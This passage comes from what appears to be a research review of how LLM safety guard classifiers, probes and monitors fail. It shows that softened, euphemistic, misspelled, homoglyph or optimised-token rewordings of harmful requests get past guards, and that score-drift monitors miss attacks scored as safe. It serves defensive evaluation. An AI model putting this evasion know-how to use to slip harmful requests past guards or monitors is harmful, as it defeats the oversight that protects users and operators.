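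| Guard | Indirect requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | Recall on refused indirect requests | Recall on answered indirect requests | Passed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |

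Gemma answered 344 requests only when they were worded more softly. The last column counts how many of these each guard let through in a wording that Gemma answered. Even the best guard let through about four in nine of them.

Much of this weakness doesn't show in AUROC. WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests but flagged only 54% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. Loosening the threshold helps some guards more than others. At a 10% false-positive rate, which is too high for most products, WildGuard let through 39 of the 344 requests and Llama Guard 3 still let through 272.

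The results also depend on which harmless prompts set the threshold. When Karne recalibrated on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chats, the thresholds for flagging a prompt had to be stricter, and Qwen3Guard let through 330 of the 344 instead of 245. Two companies could therefore both report a false-positive rate of 1% and have very different miss rates.

The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are less certain than the others. Its scores are so close to 1 that numerical noise can change some verdicts, and its verdict changed on 17% to 25% of requests between identical runs. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs. The classifier's recall on refused indirect requests was only 1.1 times its recall on answered ones, the lowest ratio of the four, but the ratio was 2.0 on direct requests.

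Severity, as well as wording, may contribute to the gap in recall between answered and refused requests. Within one wording, the two groups contain different requests, and Gemma may answer the milder ones while the guards flag the more severe ones. Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm and, pooling the four guards, found higher recall on refused requests in every category. Severity can still vary within a category. But it can't explain the rise in flag rates from indirect to blunt wording, because that comparison uses the same 647 requests.

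Karne repeated the test with a second protected model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests, 114 of the direct ones and 27 of the blunt ones. It answered 470 requests only when they were worded more softly, and the guards let through between 195 and 422 of these.

### Whether an indirect request is a milder one

Karne tested whether the indirect versions asked for something less harmful, which would have justified Gemma's answering them. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original request instead of the softened one. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Two people also read 200 of the answers next to the original requests, without being told that the model might have seen a different wording. One judged that 194 of the 200 gave the user what the original request asked for, and the other said so of all 198 that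 they rated.

These grades show that the indirect versions could obtain the same harmful help, but that doesn't necessarily mean a guard should flag every such wording. A novelist, a worried parent or a security trainer might send the same indirect question, while few people with an innocent purpose would send the blunt one. A guard that is given only the request may therefore be right to score the indirect version lower, even though a harmful answer to it would do as much damage.

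This uncertainty is greatest for dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful uses. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested how several models responded to five paraphrases of each request. On average, a model responded safely to all five for 53% of requests. For the rest, it either responded unsafely to all five or switched between safe and unsafe responses as the wording changed.

All the classifiers in Karne's experiments checked only the request, so the miss rates apply only to request checks. A product that also checks answers might stop some of the exchanges these classifiers missed.

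### Probes and combinations of classifiers

A probe reads the protected model's activations, so it might detect harmful intent that the wording hides. Karne tested two probes and Latent Guard, a simpler method that averages the model's activations over 100 harmful prompts and over 100 harmless ones, then scores a new prompt by which average it resembles more. At the 1% threshold, these three classifiers caught only 21% to 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, compared with 66% to 71% of those it refused. Each passed 259 to 270 of the 344 requests, more than any of the text guards except Llama Guard 3.

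The activations suggest why. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction, and a request's position along it is its "harm reading". Karne measured this in standard deviations of the harmless WildChat prompts. Indirect requests averaged 3.1 when Gemma refused them and 1.2 when it answered, below Latent Guard's threshold of 2.1. Across the 344 requests, the softer version that Gemma answered averaged 3.8 lower than the blunt version. A probe that relies on this reading will tend to miss the requests that the model fails to refuse.

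Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found a second reason, which depends on where in the text a probe is applied. Across 15 models, they compared scores on prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that reflects only how harmful a prompt looks should be about the same for both models, while one that reflects the decision to refuse should differ between them. At the last token of the request, the scores depended little on the model's decision, which fits Karne's explanation that softer wording lowers both the harm score and the chance of refusal. Just before the reply, the scores followed the decision closely. A probe at that position largely predicts whether the model will refuse, so it tends to miss the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

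Mishra and colleagues also compared Latent Guard with the model's own refusals, with the threshold set so that both flagged the same number of harmless prompts. The typical model refused 32% of a set of reworded harmful prompts. Latent Guard caught 23% of them when it read the last token of the request and 44% when it read the position just before the reply.

Much of that apparent gain arose because the team identified refusals by searching each reply for stock phrases. Of the 135 replies without such phrases that were checked, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in other words. This error is less likely in Karne's labels because a judge model read every response. When two people relabelled 300 of those responses, they disagreed with the model mainly by counting more of them as harmful help.

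Companies often run several classifiers, hoping one will catch what another misses. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven classifiers, flagging a request if either one flagged it. With each classifier set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the best pair let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116 requests when set to flag that same share.

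To keep the pair's total false-positive rate at 1%, Karne had to raise both thresholds, and the best pair then let through 163 requests, no better than the best single classifier. All seven together let through 184. Averaging two classifiers' scores, instead of flagging a request when either classifier did, beat the best single classifier for only one pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, which let through 133. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two classifiers missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

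### Making a request look blunter inside the guard

Flag rates rise as wording gets blunter, but that alone doesn't show what inside a guard responds to the bluntness. Karne investigated this by steering Qwen3Guard, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to its activations while it processes a text. The experiment had three steps:

1. For half of the requests, Karne recorded the activations for the indirect and blunt versions at eight of the guard's layers. The average difference between them gave a "bluntness" direction $e$, scaled to length 1, and the average length of the differences gave a distance $s$.
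2. Karne then ran the guard on indirect requests from the other half, choosing only those that Gemma had answered. The text stayed the same, but at each of the eight layers the activations $h$ of every token became $h + \alpha s e$. A strength $\alpha$ of 1 moves them as far as the average change from indirect to blunt wording.
3. Finally, Karne counted how many requests the guard flagged at each strength.

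For comparison, Karne applied pushes of the same size along three other directions. The first was the bluntness direction with its component along the guard's own harm direction removed. The second came from 450 harmless WildChat prompts, also rewritten in indirect, direct and blunt versions. The third was random.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Bluntness direction | Harm part removed | Learned from harmless text | Random direction |
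|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the guard wasn't flagging requests just because of a disturbance to its activations. The direction learned from harmless text had nearly as much effect as the original at full strength. Making a request's activations resemble those of a blunter request was therefore enough to make the guard flag it.

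This doesn't prove that Qwen3Guard detects harm mainly by bluntness. Karne removed only one harm direction, and the guard may represent harm in several, some of which could overlap with bluntness. Shifting every token at eight layers is also an artificial change. It can cause a flag, but that doesn't show that a lack of bluntness causes the misses in normal use. The experiment covered only one guard.

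### How each fix can add a new shortcut

If Qwen3Guard misses harmful requests because of their wording, training it on more wordings might help. Karne used 450 of the 647 requests for training and kept the other 197 for testing. Gemma had answered the indirect versions of 105 of those 197. Karne retrained each guard on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, then reset its threshold so that it flagged 1% of the WildChat prompts.

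The table shows averages of three training runs. The second column of figures gives the share of harmless prompts flagged when ordinary prompts are rewritten indirectly. The third gives the share flagged in XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words. The last column gives recall on persuasively worded harmful requests from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that rewrites requests in 20 ways. Five of these are persuasion techniques, such as claiming that an expert endorses the request.

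| Harmful training examples | Harmless training examples | Recall on answered indirect requests | Indirect harmless flagged | XSTest harmless flagged | Recall on persuasive requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 12% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts and OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 0% |
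| Three wordings | Ordinary prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 58% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 36% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings and OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 4% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings, more with alarming words, and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 23% |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings raised recall on the answered indirect requests from 24% to 98%. But the guard also began to flag 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests, because that style appeared mostly under the harmful label in training. LMI, the statistic that Tasawong and colleagues used to find revealing words, can measure this cue too. Indirect harmful requests made up a sixth of the training examples. Assuming none of the ordinary prompts was indirect, the LMI of indirect wording for the label "harmful" is $\frac{1}{6} \times \log 2$, or about 0.116, so it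 is about as strong a cue as the common word in the earlier invented example.

To remedy this, Karne added harmless requests in the same three wordings. Indirect wording was then equally common under both labels, so its LMI dropped to zero. The guard flagged 1.1% of the harmless indirect requests and still caught 89% of the harmful indirect requests that had been answered. Its recall on persuasive requests fell from 58% to 36%, which suggests that the earlier guard had caught many of them because of their indirect style.

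Adding hard negatives is a more common remedy for false alarms, but here it made the guard miss many more indirect requests. When Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench to the training set that had harmful requests only in their original wording, recall on the answered indirect requests fell from 42% to about 4%. OR-Bench prompts tend to approach sensitive subjects indirectly, while only 14 of the 647 original harmful requests were indirect. The guard could therefore lower its training loss by treating indirect wording as a sign of safety. WildGuard could do the same with refusals, which were always labelled unharmful in the data that Feng and colleagues counted.

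Adding the OR-Bench prompts to the training set with rewrites under both labels did less harm to the guard's recall on the test requests. That recall stayed at 91%, but recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 4%. If we count all the OR-Bench prompts as indirect, this training set had twice as many indirect harmless examples as indirect harmful ones. The guard still recognised Karne's style of rewriting but lost most of its gain on a different indirect style.

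Every retrained guard in the table flagged more of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words, than the original guard did. This included the guard trained on harmful requests in their original wording. The guards probably learned to treat words such as "kill" as a sign of harm, because ordinary harmless prompts rarely contain them. For the last guard in the table, Karne added 450 harmless requests with alarming words, each in three wordings, and a penalty for moving the scores of harmless examples away from those the original guard gave. This reduced false alarms on XSTest from 9.4% to 4.8%, but recall on persuasive requests fell to 23%.

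The training set also needs ordinary text. In one variant, Karne used the requests with alarming words as the only harmless examples, and the guard then gave very high harm scores to 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts. To bring the false-positive rate back to 1%, Karne had to raise the threshold to 0.9995, which reduced recall on the answered indirect requests to 40%.

These results support Karne's conclusion that each style of wording should appear in the training data under both labels. This is hard to do because a developer has to think of the styles in advance. The 89% recall probably overstates how well the method would work on new styles, because the same procedure produced the training and test rewrites. On 24 outside collections, which include the persuasive requests, training on three wordings under both labels raised average recall from 44% to 55%.

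The main pattern also appeared in Llama Guard 3. Harmful rewrites alone raised its recall on the answered indirect requests from 5% to 99%, but it then flagged 38% of indirect harmless text. Using both harmful and harmless rewrites gave 91% recall and cut those false alarms to 1.3%. However, it flagged 30% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a much worse result than Qwen3Guard's.

### When ordinary paraphrases change the verdict

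Karne deliberately changed the wording from indirect to blunt. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, asked whether guards also change their verdicts when a paraphrase isn't meant to be more or less explicit, though they paraphrased answers rather than requests. In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." 0.41, below the 0.5 threshold for a safe verdict.

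The team tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A language model paraphrased each answer several times, then removed paraphrases it judged to have a different meaning. An answer counted as flipped if at least one remaining paraphrase got a different verdict from the original. Fewer than 1% of answers flipped when the guard had confidently rated the original safe (a score of at least 0.75), but between 36% and 75% flipped when it had confidently rated the original unsafe (a score of at most 0.25). Paraphrasing was much more likely to make these guards miss an answer they had confidently flagged than to make them flag one they had confidently passed.

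The high figures warrant some caution because a single changed verdict counts as a flip, so the rate grows with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, about 40% of answers with ten paraphrases would flip ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). The unsafe group may also have been small, since rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% are typical of small counts.

Some of the paraphrases probably changed the meaning too. A small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, filtered them. On a standard test of sentence similarity, human raters judged only 64% of the pairs it accepted to be close in meaning. That share rose above 90% only at a much stricter setting, where the model recognised fewer than 7% of the true paraphrases. One printed example turns "Don't let anyone in." into "Prevent any unauthorized access." The second sentence allows authorised people in, so a guard model could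 reasonably score it differently.

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to be more consistent, without using any labels. For each set of $n$ paraphrases with safety scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, they chose a common target $\hat{p}$ and minimised the average distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

When the target was the mean score, the guards became more consistent partly by labeling almost everything safe, and their accuracy on the BeaverTails dataset fell slightly. A target that ignores outliers worked better. For example, if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile of the scores. Averaged over the three confidence groups, this target reduced the flip rate of the larger Llama Guard 3 from 45% to 25% and that of the smaller ShieldGemma from 35% to 7%. Accuracy rose for five of the six guards.

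The improvement did not always carry over to new styles when the team tested the guards on paraphrases in the style of Shakespeare, legal documents, melodrama and pirate talk. On answers that the larger Granite Guardian had confidently called safe, the flip rate rose from 19% before training to 27% after. Making scores more consistent can also make a guard less accurate. If it wrongly passes most wordings of a harmful text, pulling their scores together can make it pass the rest. Karne's training avoids this because every rewrite of a harmful request carries the harmful label, but someone has to supply that label.

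In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found much smaller effects from English paraphrases and included a control that Pinneri and Louizos lacked. They tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action, such as sending an e-mail, is safe. They changed only the user's request and kept the actions and the rest of the record the same. For the control, they changed only the spacing.

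The control made a large difference for some models. The general model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing changed, and between 12.4% and 14.9% when the team reworded the request. Without the control, nearly all of this noise would have looked like sensitivity to wording. Subtracting each guard's rate in the control leaves at most 1.4% of verdicts changed by rewording for any general model. Guards built for agents were less stable, and the same calculation gives 3.5% for ShieldAgent.

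This doesn't contradict Karne's result, because the two experiments changed different things. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took ordinary requests, such as finding a hotel, and added typos or made them shorter, more polite or more casual. The guards were judging the agent's action and had the request only as context. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard in the test, gave the same verdicts when the team removed the request. We therefore can't infer from its stability how well it would judge a harmful request in unfamiliar wording.

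Translating the requests had a larger effect than rewording them in English. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the team translated the requests into Swahili, compared with 1.6% in the control. Nemotron Nano 9B missed more unsafe actions in all five languages tested, and its recall fell by 7.4 percentage points in Amharic. Karne's harmful requests were all single messages in English, so that study doesn't show how much more would get through in other languages or when a user spreads an indirect request over several messages.

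## Ten guard models tested on newly written attacks

Karne changed only the wording of each request. A new attack may also concern an unfamiliar subject or take an unfamiliar form, and a guard may do well on a public benchmark only because its developer trained it on the same prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guard models on prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate guard overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the guards may have trained on the public prompts. The drop is real for Qwen3Guard, but there are other explanations for it, and for some guards the drop mostly disappears when examined more closely.

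### Public prompts and new ones

The public set combines jailbreaks that people shared online in 2022 and 2023, a second collection of jailbreaks, plain harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, and ordinary conversations from the OpenAssistant collection. Most of the new prompts instead present a request as part of someone's work or private troubles. Young ran every prompt once through each guard, used rules to turn the output into a verdict, and counted any output without a readable verdict as an error.

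The guards did worst on 28 prompts framed as business matters, such as security testing or research on competitors, with an average error rate of 97%. The rate was 89% for ten prompts at the edge of a typical policy, 84% each for ten that built an elaborate scenario and ten that relied on emotional pressure, and 77% for 47 framed as research. On JailbreakBench's plain requests, the rate was 9% to 28%, depending on the category.

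### How much of the gap comes from harmless prompts

Accuracy is a poor way to compare the two sets because 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful, while the public set contains many harmless ones. The exact number of harmless prompts is unclear. The rows of the dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, 610 of them harmless, but the stated totals are 1,445 and 510. The stated totals match the other published counts if JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts are left out, which gives a public set of 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. A guard that let every prompt through would then classify about 38% of the public set correctly and 7% of the new one, a gap of about 32 points even if it had memorised nothing.

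Recall avoids this problem, and we can estimate it from the published accuracies. The last column below gives a range because there are no separate results for the ten harmless new prompts. Young's comparison of public and new prompts covers nine of the ten guards.

| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Recall on public prompts | Recall on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
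| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | about 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | about 49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24–32% |
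| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points of accuracy on the new prompts, but its recall was about the same on both sets. Most of its public score came from correctly passing harmless conversations. Qwen3Guard's recall fell from about 90% to about a third, so the mix of harmful and harmless prompts can't explain its drop.

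Young concludes that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B generalised best, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points between the public prompts and the new ones. But its accuracy was already low, since it flagged only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and got a third of the harmless ones wrong. The drop is also within the margin of error for the new prompts, which is ±8.2 points. The guard failed on 50% of all harmful prompts, calling 12.5% safe and giving no usable verdict on nearly 38%, in some cases because it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. An operator who chose the guard with the smallest drop in accuracy would prefer it to Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, which did about as well on the new prompts and far better on the public ones.

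### Whether the guards had seen the benchmarks

Benchmark contamination means that test examples, or close copies of them, were in the training data. A contaminated guard can recognise a test prompt and still miss a similar one. Young acknowledges that the experiment can't prove contamination and that a difference in style could produce the same gap. The new prompts are less direct than most public ones, and their designer chose framings that seemed likely to work.

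Karne's experiment gives good reason to suspect that style contributes to the misses. For every request, at least one of the direct and blunt versions was newly written, yet Qwen3Guard caught the great majority of both and fewer than half of the indirect versions. New text alone was not enough to evade the guard, although the requests' subjects came from public benchmarks and may have been familiar.

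Public prompts aren't necessarily easy either. In Young's results, the guards' average error rate on the two public jailbreak collections was 55% to 57%. Qwen3Guard did much better, so it may well have been trained on these jailbreaks or similar ones. But developers should train on similar attacks, and doing so is contamination only if the training data includes the test prompts themselves.

To separate contamination from difficulty, a researcher could write a twin for each public prompt, with the same harm, directness, length and format but new text. The test would also need a guard that cannot have seen the benchmark, for example because its developer finished training it before the benchmark came out. If $R$ is recall, the effect of exposure is then

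$$(R_{\text{public}} - R_{\text{twin}})_{\text{exposed}} - (R_{\text{public}} - R_{\text{twin}})_{\text{unexposed}}$$

Suppose the exposed guard flags 90% of the public prompts and 75% of their twins, while the unexposed guard flags 70% and 65%. The unexposed guard's drop suggests that the twins are about 5 points harder, so exposure accounts for the other 10 points of the exposed guard's drop. Rewriting the twins in a business framing would measure the effect of style separately.

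Bassani and Sanchez (2025) came close to this design in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. They took DeepInception, a published jailbreak template that wraps a request in layers of fiction, and rewrote it while keeping its logic. They put the same 100 harmful requests into both versions and 100 harmless requests into the original. The table shows averages over five fictional settings for four of their 15 models.

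| Guard model | Harmful requests missed, original template | Harmful requests missed, rewritten template | Harmless requests flagged, original template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 17% | 98% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 27% | 76% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8% | 56% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 66% | 72% | 0% |

Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma models may have been trained on DeepInception or something like it. The results on harmless requests support this for Granite Guardian 3 8B, which flagged nearly everything inside the original template and so seems to have recognised the template itself. They don't support it for ShieldGemma 9B, which flagged none of the harmless requests inside the original template and missed about as many harmful ones there as it did without any template (28%). It seems to have classified the request itself in the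 original template but failed to identify it in the rewritten version, which may just be harder to read.

### New wording, new subjects and new formats

An attack can be new in its wording, subject or format, and a guard that catches one kind may miss another. Young's new prompts differ from the public ones in wording and partly in subject. Some concern a shop's returns policy, a subject few guards' lists of harms cover. The results don't separate the effects of these two differences.

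Bassani and Sanchez rewrote 100 openly harmful prompts by hand, keeping the subject of each but using euphemisms, metaphors and ambiguous phrases. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1% of the original prompts and 32% of the rewritten ones. ShieldGemma 9B's miss rate rose from 28% to 49%. The four Granite Guardian models missed only 3% to 9% of the rewritten prompts.

Misspellings also got past many guards. The team tried five types of typing error, putting one error into each keyword. For 20% of the harmful prompts, at least one type got past Llama Guard 3 8B. Counted the same way, the Granite Guardian models missed at most 5%, but they also flagged 10% to 50% of harmless prompts with mixed typing errors, compared with 1% to 3% when there were no errors. When the team replaced letters with similar-looking characters, the Granite Guardian models flagged at least 99% of the harmful prompts and 92% to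 99% of the harmless ones. They had evidently learned to treat the disguise as a sign of harm. The study didn't include harmless prompts with veiled wording, so these models' good results on veiled wording might have the same cause.

*GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested guards on new subjects, using over 1,000 rules extracted from more than 150 policies in eight fields, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity. Language models wrote texts that break a rule and harmless counterparts on the same topic, more than 100,000 examples in all. The same guard's recall varied widely between fields. Llama Guard 4 flagged 76% of the harmful cybersecurity texts, 55% to 60% of those from social media and under 4% of those that break rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. WildGuard flagged at least 85% of the harmful social media texts but only half of those about writing code. Some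 of these failures reflect differences in policy, since a guard can't be expected to enforce rules it wasn't given.

A new format can be easier for guards to classify. Kang and colleagues presented cases about code and cybersecurity both as single messages and as conversations. Of the 14 guards that performed well enough to compare, 12 had a higher F1 on conversations than on single messages for code, and 13 did for cybersecurity. They think this is because the chatbot's replies and the earlier messages reveal more about what the user wants. The very long prompts in Kramár and colleagues' tests were harder to classify because the extra text was padding.

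| Test | New wording | New subject | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, new prompts | Yes | Partly | No |
| Bassani and Sanchez, misspelled and veiled prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Kang and colleagues, eight fields | Partly | Yes | No |
| Kang and colleagues, conversations | Partly | No | Yes |

### Why the rankings differ

Kang and colleagues also took harmful texts that five leading guards had all flagged and added passages designed to mislead a classifier. Granite Guardian 5B had one of the best F1 scores on ordinary texts but missed 92.8% of the altered ones. WildGuard missed 19.8%, but that figure covers only harmful texts, so it may be low partly because WildGuard flags the added passages themselves. In Bassani and Sanchez's tests, the Granite Guardian models that did so well on misspellings missed between 93% and 100% of harmful prompts when a search program chose four tokens to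 add to each one. A guard's rank on misspelled text is therefore a poor predictor of its rank under optimised attacks.

Rankings also depend on what a test counts as harmful. Llama Guard 3 8B had a recall of about 22% on Young's public prompts, most of which are jailbreaks. Bassani and Sanchez put openly harmful requests into 84 templates from one of the same jailbreak collections, and the same guard flagged 90% of the results. Young labels all the jailbreaks harmful, but those shared online often set up an unrestricted persona without yet asking for anything harmful. Llama Guard's categories describe harms rather than jailbreak techniques, so it is unlikely to flag a persona alone. Other guards do flag the technique. MD-Judge, from academic researchers, flagged 89% of harmless requests placed in the 84 templates, compared with 8% for Llama Guard 3 8B. This behaviour raises a guard's score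 on tests that label every jailbreak harmful, but lowers it on tests that include harmless requests in jailbreak templates.

The test by Harsh and colleagues measures something different again, because about 85% of its 79,331 texts, including all the harmless ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentences from the web. The team labelled a sentence unsafe if Perspective, the older toxicity classifier, scored it above 0.5. Raising this cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 would change the labels of about two thirds of all the texts in the benchmark, but not the order of the top guards.

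This helps to explain why gpt-oss-safeguard came 13th out of 14, with a recall of 25%, although it let through the fewest indirect requests of any single classifier in Karne's experiment. In Harsh and colleagues' test, its recall was 81% on HarmBench, which consists of requests for harmful help, and 20% on the web sentences, many of which are insulting or profane but don't ask for anything. gpt-oss-safeguard also applied different policies in the two studies.

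Even the instruction around the text can change a guard's ranking. Young tried seven instruction templates on five guards. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's changed by only one point. How Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label was scored may matter more. Young mentions only "safe" and "unsafe" when describing how this guard's output was parsed. If "controversial" counted as safe or unreadable, some of Qwen3Guard's apparent misses were texts it had marked as doubtful.

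### When the label is in dispute

Some recorded errors may be mistakes in the benchmark labels. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, built a small guard model and read a sample of its errors on five public benchmarks. They judged that a substantial share came from ambiguous or wrong labels. The guard passed two prompts labelled unsafe, one asking how to "wipe out the competition and emerge victorious" and the other asking for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character. It also flagged a request to find a hit man that the benchmark labels safe.

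Some labels make sense only in the text's original context. Aegis 2.0 contains fragments of longer conversations, such as "Yes, that is the one." Annotators labelled them unsafe based on the whole conversation, but a guard model given only the fragment lacks the information to reach the same label.

Zaratiana and colleagues judged their own model's errors and give no counts, so their analysis shows that disputed labels exist but not how common they are. They also found many genuine errors. For example, the guard flagged a question about the least enjoyable part of family gatherings as hateful and failed to flag harmful requests placed inside long stories.

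Several of Young's new prompts have debatable labels too. One asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign against it. Another comes from a customer who missed a return deadline because of a death in the family. The labellers agreed very closely, but they may have shared an idea of harm that differed from that of the guards' developers.

Disputed labels could account for part of Qwen3Guard's drop in recall on the new prompts, but probably not most of it. The guard flagged at most 49 of the 135 harmful new prompts. If 45 of the labels were wrong and Qwen3Guard had correctly passed all 45 of those prompts, its recall on the other 90 would still be at most 54%. About 80 labels would have to be wrong for its recall to reach the 90% it achieved on public prompts.

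### Whether an operator would notice

A company that runs a guard usually doesn't know the correct label of each request, so it can't see recall fall. It can see the guard's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether changes in the scores reveal a shift. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

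$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)|$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. If 98% of the earlier scores were below 0.5 but only 70% of the recent ones are, $D$ is at least 0.28. The monitor raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a threshold that Leong set using streams of harmless prompts.

Each of the 800 test runs fed a classifier 500 harmless prompts and then 300 from a different collection, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or known jailbreaks. The monitor correctly detected the change in 86.8% of runs, and with a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average. In the remaining runs, it raised a false alarm, either before the change or on a separate stream of harmless prompts.

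These results describe a sudden switch from harmless to mostly harmful traffic, which is much easier to notice than a few new attacks among ordinary requests. They also don't measure whether the classifier had become less accurate. A classifier that correctly gave every harmful prompt a high score would still set off the monitor's alarm.

The more dangerous case is an attack that the classifier scores as safe. Leong took 22 harmful prompts with added text that a search program had optimised to get past a classifier built on DeBERTa. The monitor on that classifier failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. The formula shows why. If a share $\pi$ of recent traffic is new, the underlying value of $D$ is

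$$D = \pi \max_x |F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)|$$

If the attacks' scores are distributed like those of ordinary text, the two distributions on the right are the same, so $D$ is zero regardless of how many attacks there are.

Rare attacks are also hard to notice, even if their scores are unusual, because the maximum on the right of the formula can't exceed 1. Attacks that make up 1% of traffic can therefore shift $D$ by at most 0.01. Chance differences between two sets of 100 scores are far larger, and a standard test at the 5% level requires a $D$ of about 0.19. In one of Leong's simulations, the monitor detected the change in 80% of runs only when at least 20% of the traffic was new. A method that adds up small deviations over time detected a 4% share but took about 930 prompts. Real traffic also varies for harmless reasons. On a mixture of harmless prompts from different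 sources, the original monitor raised 5.4 times as many false alarms until Leong recalibrated it.

Comparing two classifiers' scores can reveal some attacks that one of them misses. In another test, Llama Guard 3 flagged 37 of 49 attacked prompts that the DeBERTa classifier had scored as safe. But an attacker can target both classifiers at once. When Leong optimised the added text against two related classifiers together, with full access to their parameters, both scored 11 of 20 prompts as safe. The comparison also fails when both classifiers miss the same text for the same reason, as most pairs tended to do with Karne's indirect requests.

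The remaining option is to have people read a sample of the requests that passed, which is slow when harmful requests are rare. In the earlier example of a service with a million requests, the classifier let through 989,110, of which 100 were harmful. A reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 requests, on average, to find each harmful one.

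## Injection detectors that block harmless text

Operators can find false alarms more easily than misses, because a classifier blocks far fewer requests than it passes and users complain when it blocks theirs. Prompt injection detectors are especially prone to false alarms. An injection is text meant to replace the instructions a model is following, so attackers write about instructions, rules, overrides and system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model). Programmers, security staff and chatbot developers use the same words in ordinary questions.

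### Words that attacks share with ordinary questions

ProtectAI's open detector labels the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" an injection. Li and Liu (2024) built a test called NotInject in *InjecGuard* to measure how often detectors mislabel harmless text this way. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in injections than in harmless prompts, and kept 113 after GPT-4o-mini and three human evaluators screened them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of these words. ProtectAI's detector flagged 43% of the sentences, compared with 14% of ordinary harmless text. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99%, but it also flagged 73% of ordinary harmless text, so the chosen words explain only part of its result.

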